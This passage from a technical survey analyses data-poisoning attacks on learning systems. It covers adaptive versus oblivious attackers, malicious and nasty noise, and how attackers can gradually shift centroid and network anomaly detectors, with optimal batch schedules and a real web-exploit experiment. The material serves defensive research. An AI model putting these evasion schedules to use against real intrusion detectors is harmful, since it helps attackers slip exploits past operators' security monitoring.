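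### Extending the result to deletion and replacement

Blanc and Valiant found a different proof, which covers every type of corruption that can be expressed as a cap of 1 on the average cost per point. Deletion fits if the attacker's only option is to replace a point with an empty placeholder, at a cost of $1/\nu$. For addition, a share $\nu$ of the sample consists of placeholders from the start, which the attacker can fill at zero cost but without changing the real points.

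Let $d$ be the largest number of values that any single point can have after the attack, including its original value. Then subsampling works with

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right).$$

The guarantee applies to any yes-or-no test of the algorithm's output, such as whether the estimate is off by more than 1. The highest probability of a "yes" that an adaptive attacker can force from the subsampled algorithm is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest that an oblivious attacker can force from the original.

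When the attacker only deletes points, $d$ is 2, because each point either stays or goes. It is also 2 when he only flips binary labels. In both cases the number of possible data points has no effect on $N$. When he can replace a point with anything, $d$ is the number of possible data points, and $\ln d$ is about 0.7 times the number of bits needed to write one down.

Polynomial growth can still require a very large number of examples. For $n=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an attacker who deletes examples, the formula gives about $5\times10^{11}$, not counting the unknown constant. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure of their threat model should try subsampling anyway. Particular problems may need far fewer examples than the general bound, but the theorem gives no guarantee for someone who trains on, for example, a random half of the data.

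Some adaptive attacks have a different effect from every single oblivious attack, so the theorem cannot be proved by matching each adaptive attack to one oblivious attack. Take fair tosses of 0 or 1 and an attacker who may change half of them. He sees which value is rarer and changes it to the other, so the sample becomes all 0s or all 1s, with equal probability. No single oblivious attack can do this, because its points are independent draws from one distribution, while here each point is equally likely to be 0 or 1 but any two always match. An oblivious attacker can get the same result by tossing a coin in advance and committing to all 0s on heads and all 1s on tails. The coin toss gives him no advantage, since one of the two fixed attacks must do at least as well as the average of both.

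Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive attack comes within $\varepsilon$ of a lottery of this kind over oblivious attacks. To construct the lottery, they condition on the values of some randomly chosen points in the corrupted sample, at most $K$ of them. These points carry information about what the attacker did. By a strengthened form of a result called the pinning lemma, small groups of the remaining points are then close to independent, with an error of at most about

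$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{2K}}+\frac{2nK}{N}.$$

Conditioning on more points therefore brings the rest closer to independence, provided $N$ is large enough. But it can also select unusual samples, in which the attacker may seem to have exceeded the budget, and this adds an error of roughly $n\sqrt{K\ln d/(2N)}$. To bring the error from the remaining dependence down to $\varepsilon$, $K$ must be of order $n^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$. Bringing the second error down to $\varepsilon$ then requires $N$ of order $n^2K\ln d/\varepsilon^2$, and substituting for $K$ gives the theorem's $n^4(\ln d)^2/\varepsilon^4$.

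The theorem also applies to malicious noise, where the attacker sees earlier data points but not later ones. This attacker is at least as strong as Huber's oblivious attacker and no stronger than one who adds points after seeing all the data. Because subsampling makes those two equivalent, malicious noise is equivalent to both.

### Problems where seeing the sample still matters

The equivalence allows the defender to collect more data. For a fixed amount of data, an adaptive attacker can be much stronger.

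Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, proved this for a standard problem. The data come from a normal distribution in $p$ dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and the learner must decide whether the mean is zero or at least a distance $\alpha$ from zero. Without an attacker, about $\sqrt p/\alpha^2$ samples are enough: the learner averages them and checks whether the result is far from zero. With an attacker, the number needed, up to logarithmic factors, is

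$$\max\!\left(\frac{\sqrt p}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{p\nu^2}{\alpha^4}\right)\ \text{ if he is adaptive,}$$

$$\max\!\left(\frac{\sqrt p}{\alpha^2},\ \frac{p\nu^3}{\alpha^4},\ \min\!\left(\frac{p^{2/3}\nu^{2/3}}{\alpha^{8/3}},\ \frac{p\nu}{\alpha^2}\right)\right)\ \text{ if he is oblivious.}$$

For example, let $p$ be a million, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\nu=0.01$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs 100,000 samples with no attacker, about 215,000 with an oblivious one and a million with an adaptive one. In very high dimensions, the ratio of the adaptive figure to the oblivious figure approaches $1/\nu$.

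The simple averaging test suggests why seeing the data first helps an attacker. The benign points don't cancel out exactly, so their sum points in a random direction. An attacker who sees them can line up his points with that direction to make the mean look shifted, or against it to hide a real shift. An oblivious attacker can't do this because he doesn't know the direction.

Canonne and colleagues showed that the adaptive figure is the same whether the attacker can replace points of his choice or only add points. The difference between adaptive and oblivious attackers therefore comes from seeing the data, not from destroying some of it. They also point out that keeping training data secret would be a partial defence wherever oblivious attackers are weaker.

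However, that defence may not help when computing time is limited. The paper's method for the oblivious case is inefficient. The paper also gives an efficient method for the adaptive case, and evidence that no efficient method does better, even against an oblivious attacker. The evidence is a lower bound for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a class that includes many efficient methods but not all. If the bound holds for all efficient methods, secrecy doesn't help an efficient tester in this problem.

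Blanc and Valiant give a simpler case, in which the attacker deletes half of the data. The learner has to estimate the size of an unknown set from samples in which every value in the set is equally likely. The natural method is to count pairs of matching draws. We expect about 50 such pairs among 1,000 draws from 10,000 values, and half a pair among 1,000 draws from a million values. An oblivious attacker can remove half of the probability, but this can't make repeats rarer. An adaptive attacker can delete the repeats themselves, about a hundred points, after which both samples contain only distinct values. If the set may contain up to $s$ values, the learner needs roughly $\sqrt s$ samples against the oblivious attacker and roughly $s$ against the adaptive one. Some polynomial increase in sample size is therefore unavoidable, even though $d$ is only 2.

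The dependence on $d$ matters most when the number of possible data points is infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study learners that must estimate a whole distribution. A learner succeeds if its error is at most a constant multiple of the attacker's share, plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. They describe a class of distributions that a learner can estimate from finitely many samples when an oblivious attacker adds points, but can't estimate from any number of samples when the attacker is adaptive. The adaptive attacker adds the points that a deleting attacker would have removed from a sample of some other distribution in the class, so the learner can't tell the two distributions apart.

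Together with 2023 results by Ben-David and colleagues, this answers whether every class of distributions that can be estimated from clean data can also be estimated under attack.

| | Attacker adds points | Attacker deletes points |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | always | not always |
| Adaptive | not always | not always |

An oblivious attacker who deletes data can thus do harm that an oblivious attacker who adds data cannot, and an attacker who adds data can do more harm after seeing the sample. These results don't contradict Blanc and Valiant, whose sample size grows with $\ln d$, because here $d$, the number of possible points, is infinite. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived, and real computers store data to finite precision, which makes $d$ finite. But the infinite case shows that no improved proof could entirely remove the dependence on $d$.

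### The value of choosing which examples to corrupt

Once the value of seeing the sample was known up to polynomial factors, Blanc, Huang and colleagues returned to malicious and nasty noise and asked what the attacker gains from choosing which examples to replace. The gain depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs or only for one.

If the learner has to work for every distribution, choosing which examples to corrupt gains the attacker little. Suppose an efficient learner reaches error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $\nu$. Then another efficient learner reaches error $1.01(\varepsilon(1-\nu)+\nu)$ under nasty noise at the same rate. When $\varepsilon$ is the best possible error under malicious noise, $\nu/(1-\nu)$, the error under nasty noise is $2.02\nu$, which is 1% above the limit of $2\nu$ for deterministic rules.

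The proof treats each replacement as a deletion followed by an addition. If an oblivious attacker deletes a share $\nu$ of the distribution, the remainder is another distribution, and the learner works for that one too. The additions are malicious noise, which the learner already tolerates. At worst, the learner errs on everything the attacker deleted, which accounts for the extra $\nu$ in its error. Blanc and Valiant's theorem then extends the result from oblivious to adaptive attackers.

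Making the learner more reliable was also unexpectedly difficult. The usual method is to split the data, train on each part separately and use a reserved part to pick the best result. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that this method can fail when an attacker coordinates the corruption across all the parts, including the reserved one, so they had to develop a replacement.

If the learner only has to work for one distribution, such as the uniform one, the first part of the argument no longer holds, because deleting data may produce a distribution on which the learner fails. The gap can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as much of cryptography assumes. For any ratio $R$, there is a class of functions and a noise rate $\nu$ such that an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate $\nu$, but under nasty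 noise at rate $\nu/R$ no efficient learner reaches 51%, where guessing gives 50%.

Each function in this class has a secret string of bits. On some inputs, the labels give the bits of the string, each repeated many times. On the other inputs, the labels come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the string, so they look random to anyone without the key. The strings contain few 1s, so a nasty attacker can replace every example that shows a 1 with one that shows a 0 without exceeding its limit. Every string then looks like all zeros, and the learner cannot find the key.

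A malicious attacker cannot remove the examples that show a 1. He can add examples with the opposite bit, but the learner treats any bit with contradictory examples as unknown. The strings belong to an error-correcting code, so the learner can narrow the possibilities to a short list even when many bits are unknown. It then tests each candidate against the pseudorandom labels. Blanc, Huang and colleagues call this class artificial and leave open how large the gap is for more natural classes.

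For learners that ignore contradictory examples, tolerance of malicious noise guarantees some tolerance of nasty noise. Such a learner's output does not change if someone adds the same input twice, once with each label. Any algorithm that uses only averages of a function of the input multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) behaves this way, because the two examples cancel. An efficient learner of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate $\nu$ can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below $\nu/2$, with the same distribution and almost the same error. To imitate one replacement, a malicious attacker adds a contradictory copy of the benign example to cancel it, then adds the new example, so one replacement again takes two additions. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can guarantee tolerance of more than half the malicious noise rate.

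This bound does not apply to the learner for the secret strings, because that learner treats contradictions between examples as evidence of tampering. It tolerates more malicious noise than any learner that ignores contradictions, but only if the correct example remains in the data to contradict the attacker's.

### Estimating the mean of a normal distribution

A gap between adding and replacing also appears when the learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution in $p$ dimensions, again with variance 1 in every direction. Canonne and colleagues note that for this problem, unlike for testing, the learner needs the same number of samples, up to constants, against adaptive and oblivious attackers. Any remaining difference between threat models therefore comes from the type of corruption.

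With unlimited computing time, the best possible error is proportional to $\nu$ for both addition and replacement. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017), by Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors, proves that in one dimension, no estimator can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\nu$, or $1.25\nu$, under Huber's additive contamination. It also proves that the median achieves this error when $\nu$ is small. In high dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate is not accurate enough, because the errors in separate coordinates add up.

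When the attacker can only add data, an efficient algorithm by Diakonikolas and co-authors keeps the error proportional to $\nu$ in any dimension. When the attacker can also remove benign data, as in total variation contamination, efficient methods have an error of order $\nu\sqrt{\log(1/\nu)}$. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) reports that earlier near-linear-time algorithms handle both types of corruption, but that their guarantee is of this same order even when the attacker only adds data.

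The upper bound for addition is a theorem about an actual algorithm. The evidence that replacement is harder has a narrower scope. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that under total variation contamination, any statistical-query algorithm with error proportional to $\nu$ needs a running time of at least

$$p^{\,\Omega\left(\log^{1/4}(1/\nu)\right)} .$$

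The exponent grows as $\nu$ shrinks, so no polynomial in $p$ and $1/\nu$ is enough. The lower bound does not apply to Huber's model, consistent with the efficient algorithm for addition. The same paper gives a statistical-query algorithm that reaches the smaller error with about $p^{\sqrt{\log(1/\nu)}}$ queries, so the lower bound for such algorithms could not be raised to, for example, exponential time in $1/\nu$.

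An efficient algorithm that looks at individual examples could close the gap, since nobody has proved otherwise. But Blanc, Lange and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, every algorithm with proven robustness to this kind of attack could be expressed in statistical queries, so a method that closed the gap would have to differ from all of those. The gain in accuracy would be modest. Ignoring constants, the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\nu)}$ is 1.5 when the attacker controls 10% of the data, 2.1 at 1% and 3.0 at 0.01%.

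## Limiting the number of attack points and the number of retrainings

The bounds from learning theory limit the attacker's share of a data set that the learner trains on once. For a detector that keeps learning, there may be no such limit, since every request to a quiet server at night could come from the attacker. Only the number of points he can send and the number of times the detector retrains then limit the attack.

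The centroid detector starts with $n$ clean points and a fixed radius. Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data, so no benign points pull the centre back. He sends $M$ points, each at the best spot, on the edge of the ball in the direction of the target.

### Unlimited memory

If the detector never forgets and updates after every point, the $k$-th attack point adds exactly $1/(n+k)$ to the relative displacement. After $M$ points,

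$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n+k}\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{M}{n}\right).$$

The inequality comes from the harmonic series. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$ is slightly larger than $\ln m$, and the excess shrinks as $m$ grows. The displacement is the sum up to $n+M$ minus the sum up to $n$. The part we subtract has the larger excess, so the result is at most $\ln(n+M)-\ln n$. Solving for $M$ gives the number of points the attacker needs:

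$$M\;\ge\;n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

This proof is Kloft and Laskov's alternative to one that Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published in 2006.

With 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs about 6,389 points to reach $D=2$ and about 147,400 to reach $D=5$. The bound is very tight, since adding up the actual steps for $D=2$ gives 6,393. Each further radius multiplies the total data the detector must hold by $e$ (about 2.7). The number of attack points needed is also proportional to $n$, so doubling the clean data doubles it.

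Kloft and Laskov still think the result has little practical use, because a detector that never discards old data adapts too slowly to real changes in traffic.

### A fixed window

Under average-out, every new point has weight $1/n$, so each attack point adds exactly $1/n$ to the displacement. Hence

$$D=\frac{M}{n}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$, the attacker now reaches $D=2$ with 2,000 points and $D=5$ with 5,000. The exponential cost has become linear.

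Under random-out, the removed point is at the centre on average, so the expected displacement is also $M/n$. A lucky attacker can exceed this, but not by much if the window is large. With $n=1{,}000$ and $M=2{,}000$, the displacement averages 2 with a standard deviation below 0.05.

Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out much like average-out, since in both cases the attacker knows in advance what the detector will remove. But the attack on oldest-out is faster. The first $n$ points removed are all clean and lie around the original centre, well behind the current one, so each swap moves the centre by more than $1/n$. After 1,000 attack points the clean data are gone and the centre has moved 1.72 radii, compared with 1 under average-out. The detector then discards the attacker's own oldest points, which also lie behind the current centre. The centre's speed settles at $2/(n+1)$ per point, nearly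 twice that under average-out.

| Points needed with $n=1{,}000$ | $D=0.18$ | $D=1$ | $D=2$ | $D=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | 197 | 1,718 | 6,389 | 147,400 |
| Average-out | 180 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Oldest-out | 166 | 693 | 1,160 | 2,670 |

Nearest-out is harder to analyse. To find the best swap, Kloft and Laskov divide the ball into cells, one for each stored point, so that a new point in a cell replaces that cell's stored point. The best position in a cell is usually a corner. As the ball moves forward, the cell of a point left behind may end up entirely outside it. The detector will then never accept a new point that could replace the old one, which stays in the window permanently and holds the centre back. The attacker has to remove such points before this happens, even when another swap would gain more.

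They simulated this attack on a window of 100 points drawn from a normal distribution, in 2 to 100 dimensions. They set the radius so that the detector would reject 0.1% of benign points, sent 500 attack points and averaged the results over ten runs. The centre's displacement grew linearly with the number of attack points, and the slope rose with the dimension until the dimension reached the number of stored points. The centre moved about as far as it would have with unlimited memory when there were few dimensions, and faster than under average-out when there were many.

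The size of the cells explains the difference. In two dimensions, 100 points fill the ball fairly densely, so a new point always has a close neighbour, and the attacker gains little by replacing it. In 100 dimensions, the stored points are far apart, so a new point can lie well ahead of the one it replaces.

### Why forgetting helps the attacker

In all of these cases, the attacker can only add points. But a detector with a fixed window deletes a point for every one it accepts, so each accepted attack point replaces an existing point.

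With unlimited memory, the $n$ clean points have a combined weight of $n/(n+M)$ after the attacker adds $M$ points. Under average-out, each new point multiplies the clean points' combined weight by $1-1/n$, which leaves about $e^{-M/n}$ after $M$ points. In both cases, the attacker reaches displacement $D$ when this weight has fallen to about $e^{-D}$, or 13.5% for $D=2$. With 1,000 clean points, this takes 6,389 attack points under unlimited memory, because all the clean points remain and the attacker has to outweigh them. It takes only 2,000 under average-out, because each new point removes part of the clean data's weight.

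The forgetting rule also determines what kind of replacement the attacker gets. Under random-out, he gets random replacement, one point at a time. Under nearest-out, he gets a restricted form of chosen replacement, since where he places the new point determines which point is removed. A bound proved for an attacker who can only add points to a growing data set therefore does not hold for a learner with a fixed window, even if no one can change the stored data directly.

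Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window size $n$ halves the speed of the attack, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to a legitimate change in the data.

### Limiting the number of retrainings

So far the centre has moved after every accepted point. If the detector instead retrains nightly or weekly, all the points in a batch must fall inside the same ball.

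Suppose the detector has unlimited memory and retrains $T$ times. Let $N_t$ be the number of points it holds after retraining $t$, so that $N_0=n$ and $N_T=n+M$. The attacker puts each batch at the best spot on the edge of the current ball. The centre then moves by a fraction of the radius equal to the batch's share of the data, $1-N_{t-1}/N_t$. Over all retrainings,

$$D=T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}.$$

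However the attacker divides his points, the $T$ ratios in this sum multiply to $n/(n+M)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. When positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are all equal. The attacker therefore does best if the data set grows by the same factor each time, which gives

$$D\;\le\;T\left[1-\left(\frac{n}{n+M}\right)^{1/T}\right].$$

To move the centre of the ball as far as possible, the attacker must make his batches grow geometrically. With 1,000 clean points, 6,389 attack points and two retrainings, the best split is 1,718 points and then 4,671, which moves the centre by 1.26 radii. Two equal batches would move it by 1.19, and sending everything before the first retraining would move it by only 0.86. Barreno and colleagues explain that early points move the ball sooner but also add weight to it, which makes it harder to move later.

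Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reaches the same allocation through an old puzzle, which asks how far a stack of blocks can lean over an edge. The batches correspond to the blocks, and the clean data to an extra weight on the outer end of the top block. Nelson solves for the number of points:

$$M\;\ge\;n\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T}-1\right],$$

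with the displacement written as a distance divided by the radius. This is the previous bound rearranged. As $T$ grows, it approaches the earlier $n(e^D-1)$.

| Retrainings | $D$ with 6,389 points | Points for $D=2$ | Points for $D=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 1.26 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 1.46 | 26,000 | impossible |
| 5 | 1.65 | 11,860 | impossible |
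| 10 | 1.81 | 8,313 | 1,023,000 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 6,699 | 193,000 |
| After every point | 2.00 | 6,389 | 147,400 |

(All values are for $n=1{,}000$ and ignore the need for whole numbers of points.)

The displacement stays below $T$ however many points the attacker sends. After each retraining, the new centre is an average of the old centre and points inside the old ball, so it stays inside that ball, and even a huge batch only moves it close to the edge.

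This cap is a strong defence only when $T$ is close to the displacement the attacker needs. Three retrainings instead of two turn $D=2$ from impossible into merely expensive. Cutting the number from 50 to 10 costs him only about 1,600 extra points. (How long ten retrainings take depends on the operator's schedule, which is a separate limit.)

The clean starting data matter far more. Barreno and colleagues first analysed a detector whose initial data carry no weight in later training. They obtained

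$$D\;\le\;T-(T-1)\,M^{-1/(T-1)}.$$

The attacker's first point becomes the new centre, so it moves the centre by a full radius. The earlier formula then applies, with one stored point and one fewer retraining. If the model is retrained after every point, the attacker's first four points move the centre by $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14$, or 2.08 radii. Starting from 1,000 clean points, moving it that far would take about 7,000 attack points.

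Limiting the number of retrainings helps less when the detector uses a fixed window of $n$ points than when it never forgets. Under average-out, a batch of $m$ points moves the centre by $m/n$ radii, up to a full radius when the batch fills the window. Over $T$ retrainings, $M$ points therefore move the centre by $M/n$ or $T$ radii, whichever is smaller. With $n=1{,}000$, two batches of 1,000 points reach $D=2$. If the detector never forgot, no number of points could move the centre that far in two retrainings.

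### An attack on real web requests

All these calculations assume that the attacker can place a point exactly where he wants it. Kloft and Laskov tested how close a real attacker could come to this. They recorded ten days of web traffic at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin and drew 2,950 requests at random as their benign data. The targets came from 20 real exploits in Metasploit, a collection of tools for testing whether systems can be hacked.

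The detector held 250 benign requests, and its radius was set to give a 0.1% false alarm rate on them. It used the nearest-out rule because the other rules were considered trivial to attack. For each exploit, the attacker supplied all the new data until the detector accepted one instance of that exploit.

The three-byte sequences give the space nearly 17 million dimensions, so the attacker worked only in the 256 in which the benign requests varied most. He approximated the point he wanted by joining pieces of benign requests in suitable proportions. He could hide the result where a web server ignores it, such as in the body of a request that needs no body. These requests can be long, which might reveal the attack.

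All 20 attacks succeeded, after overwriting 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The displacement grew linearly with the number of attack points, at about half the rate that average-out would allow. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower growth to the approximations, including the detector's rescaling of every request to the same length in the feature space, which kept the attacker from using the best spot.

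This is good evidence that the attack is practical for someone who controls all the incoming traffic. It is weak evidence about the difference between linear and exponential growth in the number of attack points, because the exploits were so close to the ball. In a related measurement with 1,000 benign requests, the 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Over such short distances the two bounds nearly coincide. By the formulas, the farthest exploit would take 179 points with average-out and 196 with unlimited memory, only about 10% more. At $D=5$, unlimited memory would require 29 times as many points as average-out. The operator would gain more from a tighter ball, if the extra false alarms were tolerable, or from features that place exploits farther from normal traffic.

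### Slow poisoning of a network detector

Nelson's dissertation tests gradual poisoning on a more complex learner, the backbone detector that Huang and colleagues describe. The detector measures traffic on every link in five-minute slots. It finds the few directions in which these measurements vary most and treats variation in those directions as normal. It raises an alarm if too much of a measurement falls outside them. As before, the attacker adds fake traffic, called chaff, to the route he plans to flood.

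In this experiment the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding the slots it had flagged. It had a one-week window and an acceptance test, much like the centroid detector, but the centroid bounds don't apply to it directly because the attacker alters existing slots instead of adding points.

Nelson calls the attack "boiling frog", after the tale of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. The detector was first trained on a clean week. The attacker then added more chaff each week, so that average traffic on the affected links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. This geometric schedule resembles the best one against the centroid detector, but for a different reason. The centroid attacker needs ever larger batches because old data accumulate. Here the detector is retrained each week on only the previous week's data, and the attacker starts small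 so that each week's chaff gets past it.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the chaff grew by 15% a week, it missed more than 70% after three weeks. At 5% growth, it missed half after three weeks, and at 2%, it missed more than half after ten weeks. The detector discarded only about 5% of the chaff under the three slower schedules. Under the fastest, it discarded considerably more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month because the detector had learned from the chaff it let through.

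To reach a 50% miss rate in a single week, the attacker had to raise average traffic by about 18% at once. Nelson contrasts this with the 5% schedule, which reached the same rate in three weeks. Because the growth compounds, three weeks at 5% raise traffic by about 16%, so spreading the attack out seems to save the attacker little traffic by the end. Its advantage is that no single week looks very different from the one before.

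Nelson ran the same schedules against Antidote, a detector that he and his colleagues designed to withstand poisoning. Antidote measures variation with medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect, and sets its alarm threshold in a similar way. At 1% and 2% growth, the share of floods it missed kept rising, although it eventually seemed to level off, and was still below 20% after ten weeks. At 5% and 15%, the fast schedules that worked best against the ordinary detector, Antidote's miss rate peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because it discarded more of the chaff as the chaff grew.

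Nelson generated artificial traffic for these multi-week tests, using a model of daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional spikes fitted to data from Abilene, a US research network. The overall pattern of this traffic never changed. In the six months of real data, traffic changed so much that the ordinary detector often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attack. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the best case for the detector, so an attack that works there should also work in practice. This is plausible for the miss rates, but the number of weeks an attacker would need on a real network is less certain, because ordinary changes in traffic could hide the attacker's chaff or undo its effect.

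## Limiting the attacker's share of the stream

An attacker who supplies every new point can move the detector's centre any distance, given enough points. On a busy server, honest requests arrive between the attacker's own and pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov show that this pull keeps the expected displacement below a limit that depends on the attacker's share of the traffic.

In Kloft and Laskov's model, each arriving point is an attack point with probability $\nu$ and otherwise comes from the benign distribution, whose mean is the original centre. The attacker cannot influence when attack points arrive. The detector uses the average-out rule with a window of $n$ points. It is also assumed to accept every benign point, even one that lies outside the ball because the ball has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption somewhat unrealistic and later drop it.

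### The ceiling and how fast the attacker approaches it

Suppose the centre has already moved $D$ radii towards the target. An attack point at the best spot lies one radius ahead of the centre and moves it forward by $1/n$. A benign point lies on average at the original centre, $D$ radii behind, and moves it back by $D/n$. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives the expected displacement after $i$ arrivals:

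$$E(D_i)=E(D_{i-1})+\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_{i-1})}{n}.$$

The forward push stays the same throughout, while the backward pull grows with the displacement. They cancel when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement can never exceed

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the stream can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average. With 20% he can move it by 0.25 radii, and with half by exactly one radius. Waiting or taking smaller steps doesn't help him, because a centre that is further forward now will also be further forward later.

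Each arrival reduces the remaining distance to the ceiling by the same proportion, so the recursion has a simple solution:

$$E(D_i)=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right].$$

The attacker reaches half of the ceiling after about $0.69\,n/(1-\nu)$ arrivals, counting benign points as well as his own. For a window of 1,000 points:

| Attacker's share | Ceiling | Arrivals to reach half of it | Arrivals to reach 90% of it |
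|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 730 | 2,420 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 870 | 2,880 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,390 | 4,610 |
| 90% | 9 | 6,930 | 23,000 |

The attack still levels off quickly when the attacker controls only a small share of the stream. With a 5% share, he achieves half of his eventual effect within the first 730 arrivals, only about 36 of which are attack points.

Kloft and Laskov compared the formula with a two-dimensional simulation of 500,000 arrivals, with $\nu=0.05$ and a window of 100,000 points. By the end, the formula is within 1% of the ceiling, and the average of ten runs followed the predicted curve closely. The simulation used the same assumptions as the proof, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real traffic behaves this way. The large window kept chance variation small. The ceiling is a limit on the average, and a chance streak of attack points can carry the centre past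 it.

### The smallest share that can succeed

Turning the bound around gives the share that the attacker needs to reach a displacement $D$ on average:

$$\nu\;\ge\;\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The attacker needs two thirds of the stream to move the centre by two radii, and five sixths to move it by five radii. With exactly these shares, the displacement approaches $D$ but never reaches it, so he needs slightly more.

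An attacker whose share is only slightly above the minimum needs more attack points than one who controls the whole stream. With a window of 1,000 and full control of the stream, he reaches $D=0.18$ with 180 points. With a share of 16%, where the ceiling on $D$ is 0.19, he needs about 3,450 arrivals to reach the same $D$, and about 550 of them are his. Most of those points only offset the reduction in $D$ caused by benign arrivals.

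Kloft and Laskov consider the ceiling a much stronger guarantee than the exponential effort needed to attack a detector with unlimited memory, because no amount of effort lets the attacker exceed it. That is true as long as the attacker's share stays below the critical value. But the ceiling depends on the amount of honest traffic, which the operator of a small site can do little to change.

### Attack points per benign point

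$\nu/(1-\nu)$ is the number of attack points per benign point. If the attacker adds $\rho$ points per benign point, his share is $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the ceiling is $\rho$. For example, if a server receives 1,000 honest requests a day and the attacker adds 50, the ceiling is 0.05 radii, whatever the size of the window.

As with a fixed data set, random replacement differs from addition only in the attacker's share. If the attacker's 50 requests replace 50 honest ones chosen at random, 950 honest requests remain, and the ceiling rises from 0.05 to 50/950, or about 0.053. Malicious noise had the same limit, $\nu/(1-\nu)$, on a learner's error for a similar reason. In both cases the attack points have to balance the benign points that remain.

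The ceiling would be lower if the detector tested new points against a fixed region. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a related model for systems that keep learning from user feedback. At each step, the learner has a fixed probability of receiving a point from an attacker who has watched all the training so far. The paper suggests reading this probability as the fraction of hostile users. Its rule for estimating a mean is the average-out update plus random noise, with a learning rate in place of $1/n$. But its attacker must choose points from a set that doesn't move with the estimate.

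Suppose that set is the original ball. Once the centre has moved $D$ radii, the best attack point is only $1-D$ radii ahead of it, and the expected change per arrival becomes $[\nu(1-D)-(1-\nu)D]/n$, or $(\nu-D)/n$. The ceiling is $\nu$ instead of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The two ceilings hardly differ when the attacker's share is 5%. At 90%, the attacker can move the centre by at most 0.9 radii if the region is fixed, but by 9 radii if it follows the centre. Large displacements are possible only because each accepted attack point moves the region in which the next one must fall.

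### Choosing which arrivals to replace

The attacker in these models can't choose which benign points the learner loses. Kloft and Laskov don't analyse an attacker who can, but their recursion is easy to extend to that case.

A point's value is its position along the line to the target, in radii from the original centre. The benign values are assumed to lie between −1 and 1 and to average 0. The attacker now sees each benign point as it arrives and may overwrite it. The overall probability that he overwrites it is $\nu$ at every arrival, whatever has happened before.

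He does best to overwrite points at −1, because they pull the centre back hardest. The benign values average 0, so if he removes a share $\nu$ of them at −1, the rest contribute $+\nu$ per arrival instead of 0. His own points contribute another $\nu$, as before. The expected change per arrival is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl[2\nu-(1-\nu)D\bigr],$$

and the ceiling is

$$\frac{2\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

This ceiling is 0.105 for a share of 5% and 0.5 for a share of 20%, twice the ceiling under random replacement. The centre approaches it at the same rate as before.

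The attacker attains this ceiling only if at least a share $\nu$ of the benign values lie exactly at −1. Because the benign values average 0, at most half of them can lie there, so he can attain it only for shares up to one half. For larger shares, the benign points he leaves are at best all at +1, which gives a ceiling of $1/(1-\nu)$. With 80% of the stream, for example, he can reach 5 radii, compared with 4 under random replacement.

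Real data are usually less favourable to the attacker, because few benign points lie at the far edge of the ball. If the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the attacker overwrites the lowest ones, and the ceiling for a 5% share is 0.103. If the values follow a normal distribution and the radius gives 0.1% false alarms, the ceiling is about 0.086.

The advantage shrinks further when there are many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a normally distributed point is far from the centre mainly because small deviations in all directions add up. With the same false alarm rate, the standard deviation along any single line is only about 0.08 radii. Even the points that pull back hardest then do so little more than an average point, and the ceiling is about 0.062, compared with 0.053 when the points are picked at random. The factor of two is therefore the right correction for a guarantee that must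 cover all benign data within the ball, but it overstates what an attacker would gain against most detectors with many features.

### When the detector rejects honest points

The analysis so far assumes that the detector accepts every benign point. A real detector rejects benign points outside the ball, and as the ball moves towards the target, it excludes the points that would have pulled it back most strongly. The attacker therefore gets some of the benefit of chosen replacement without being able to delete any points.

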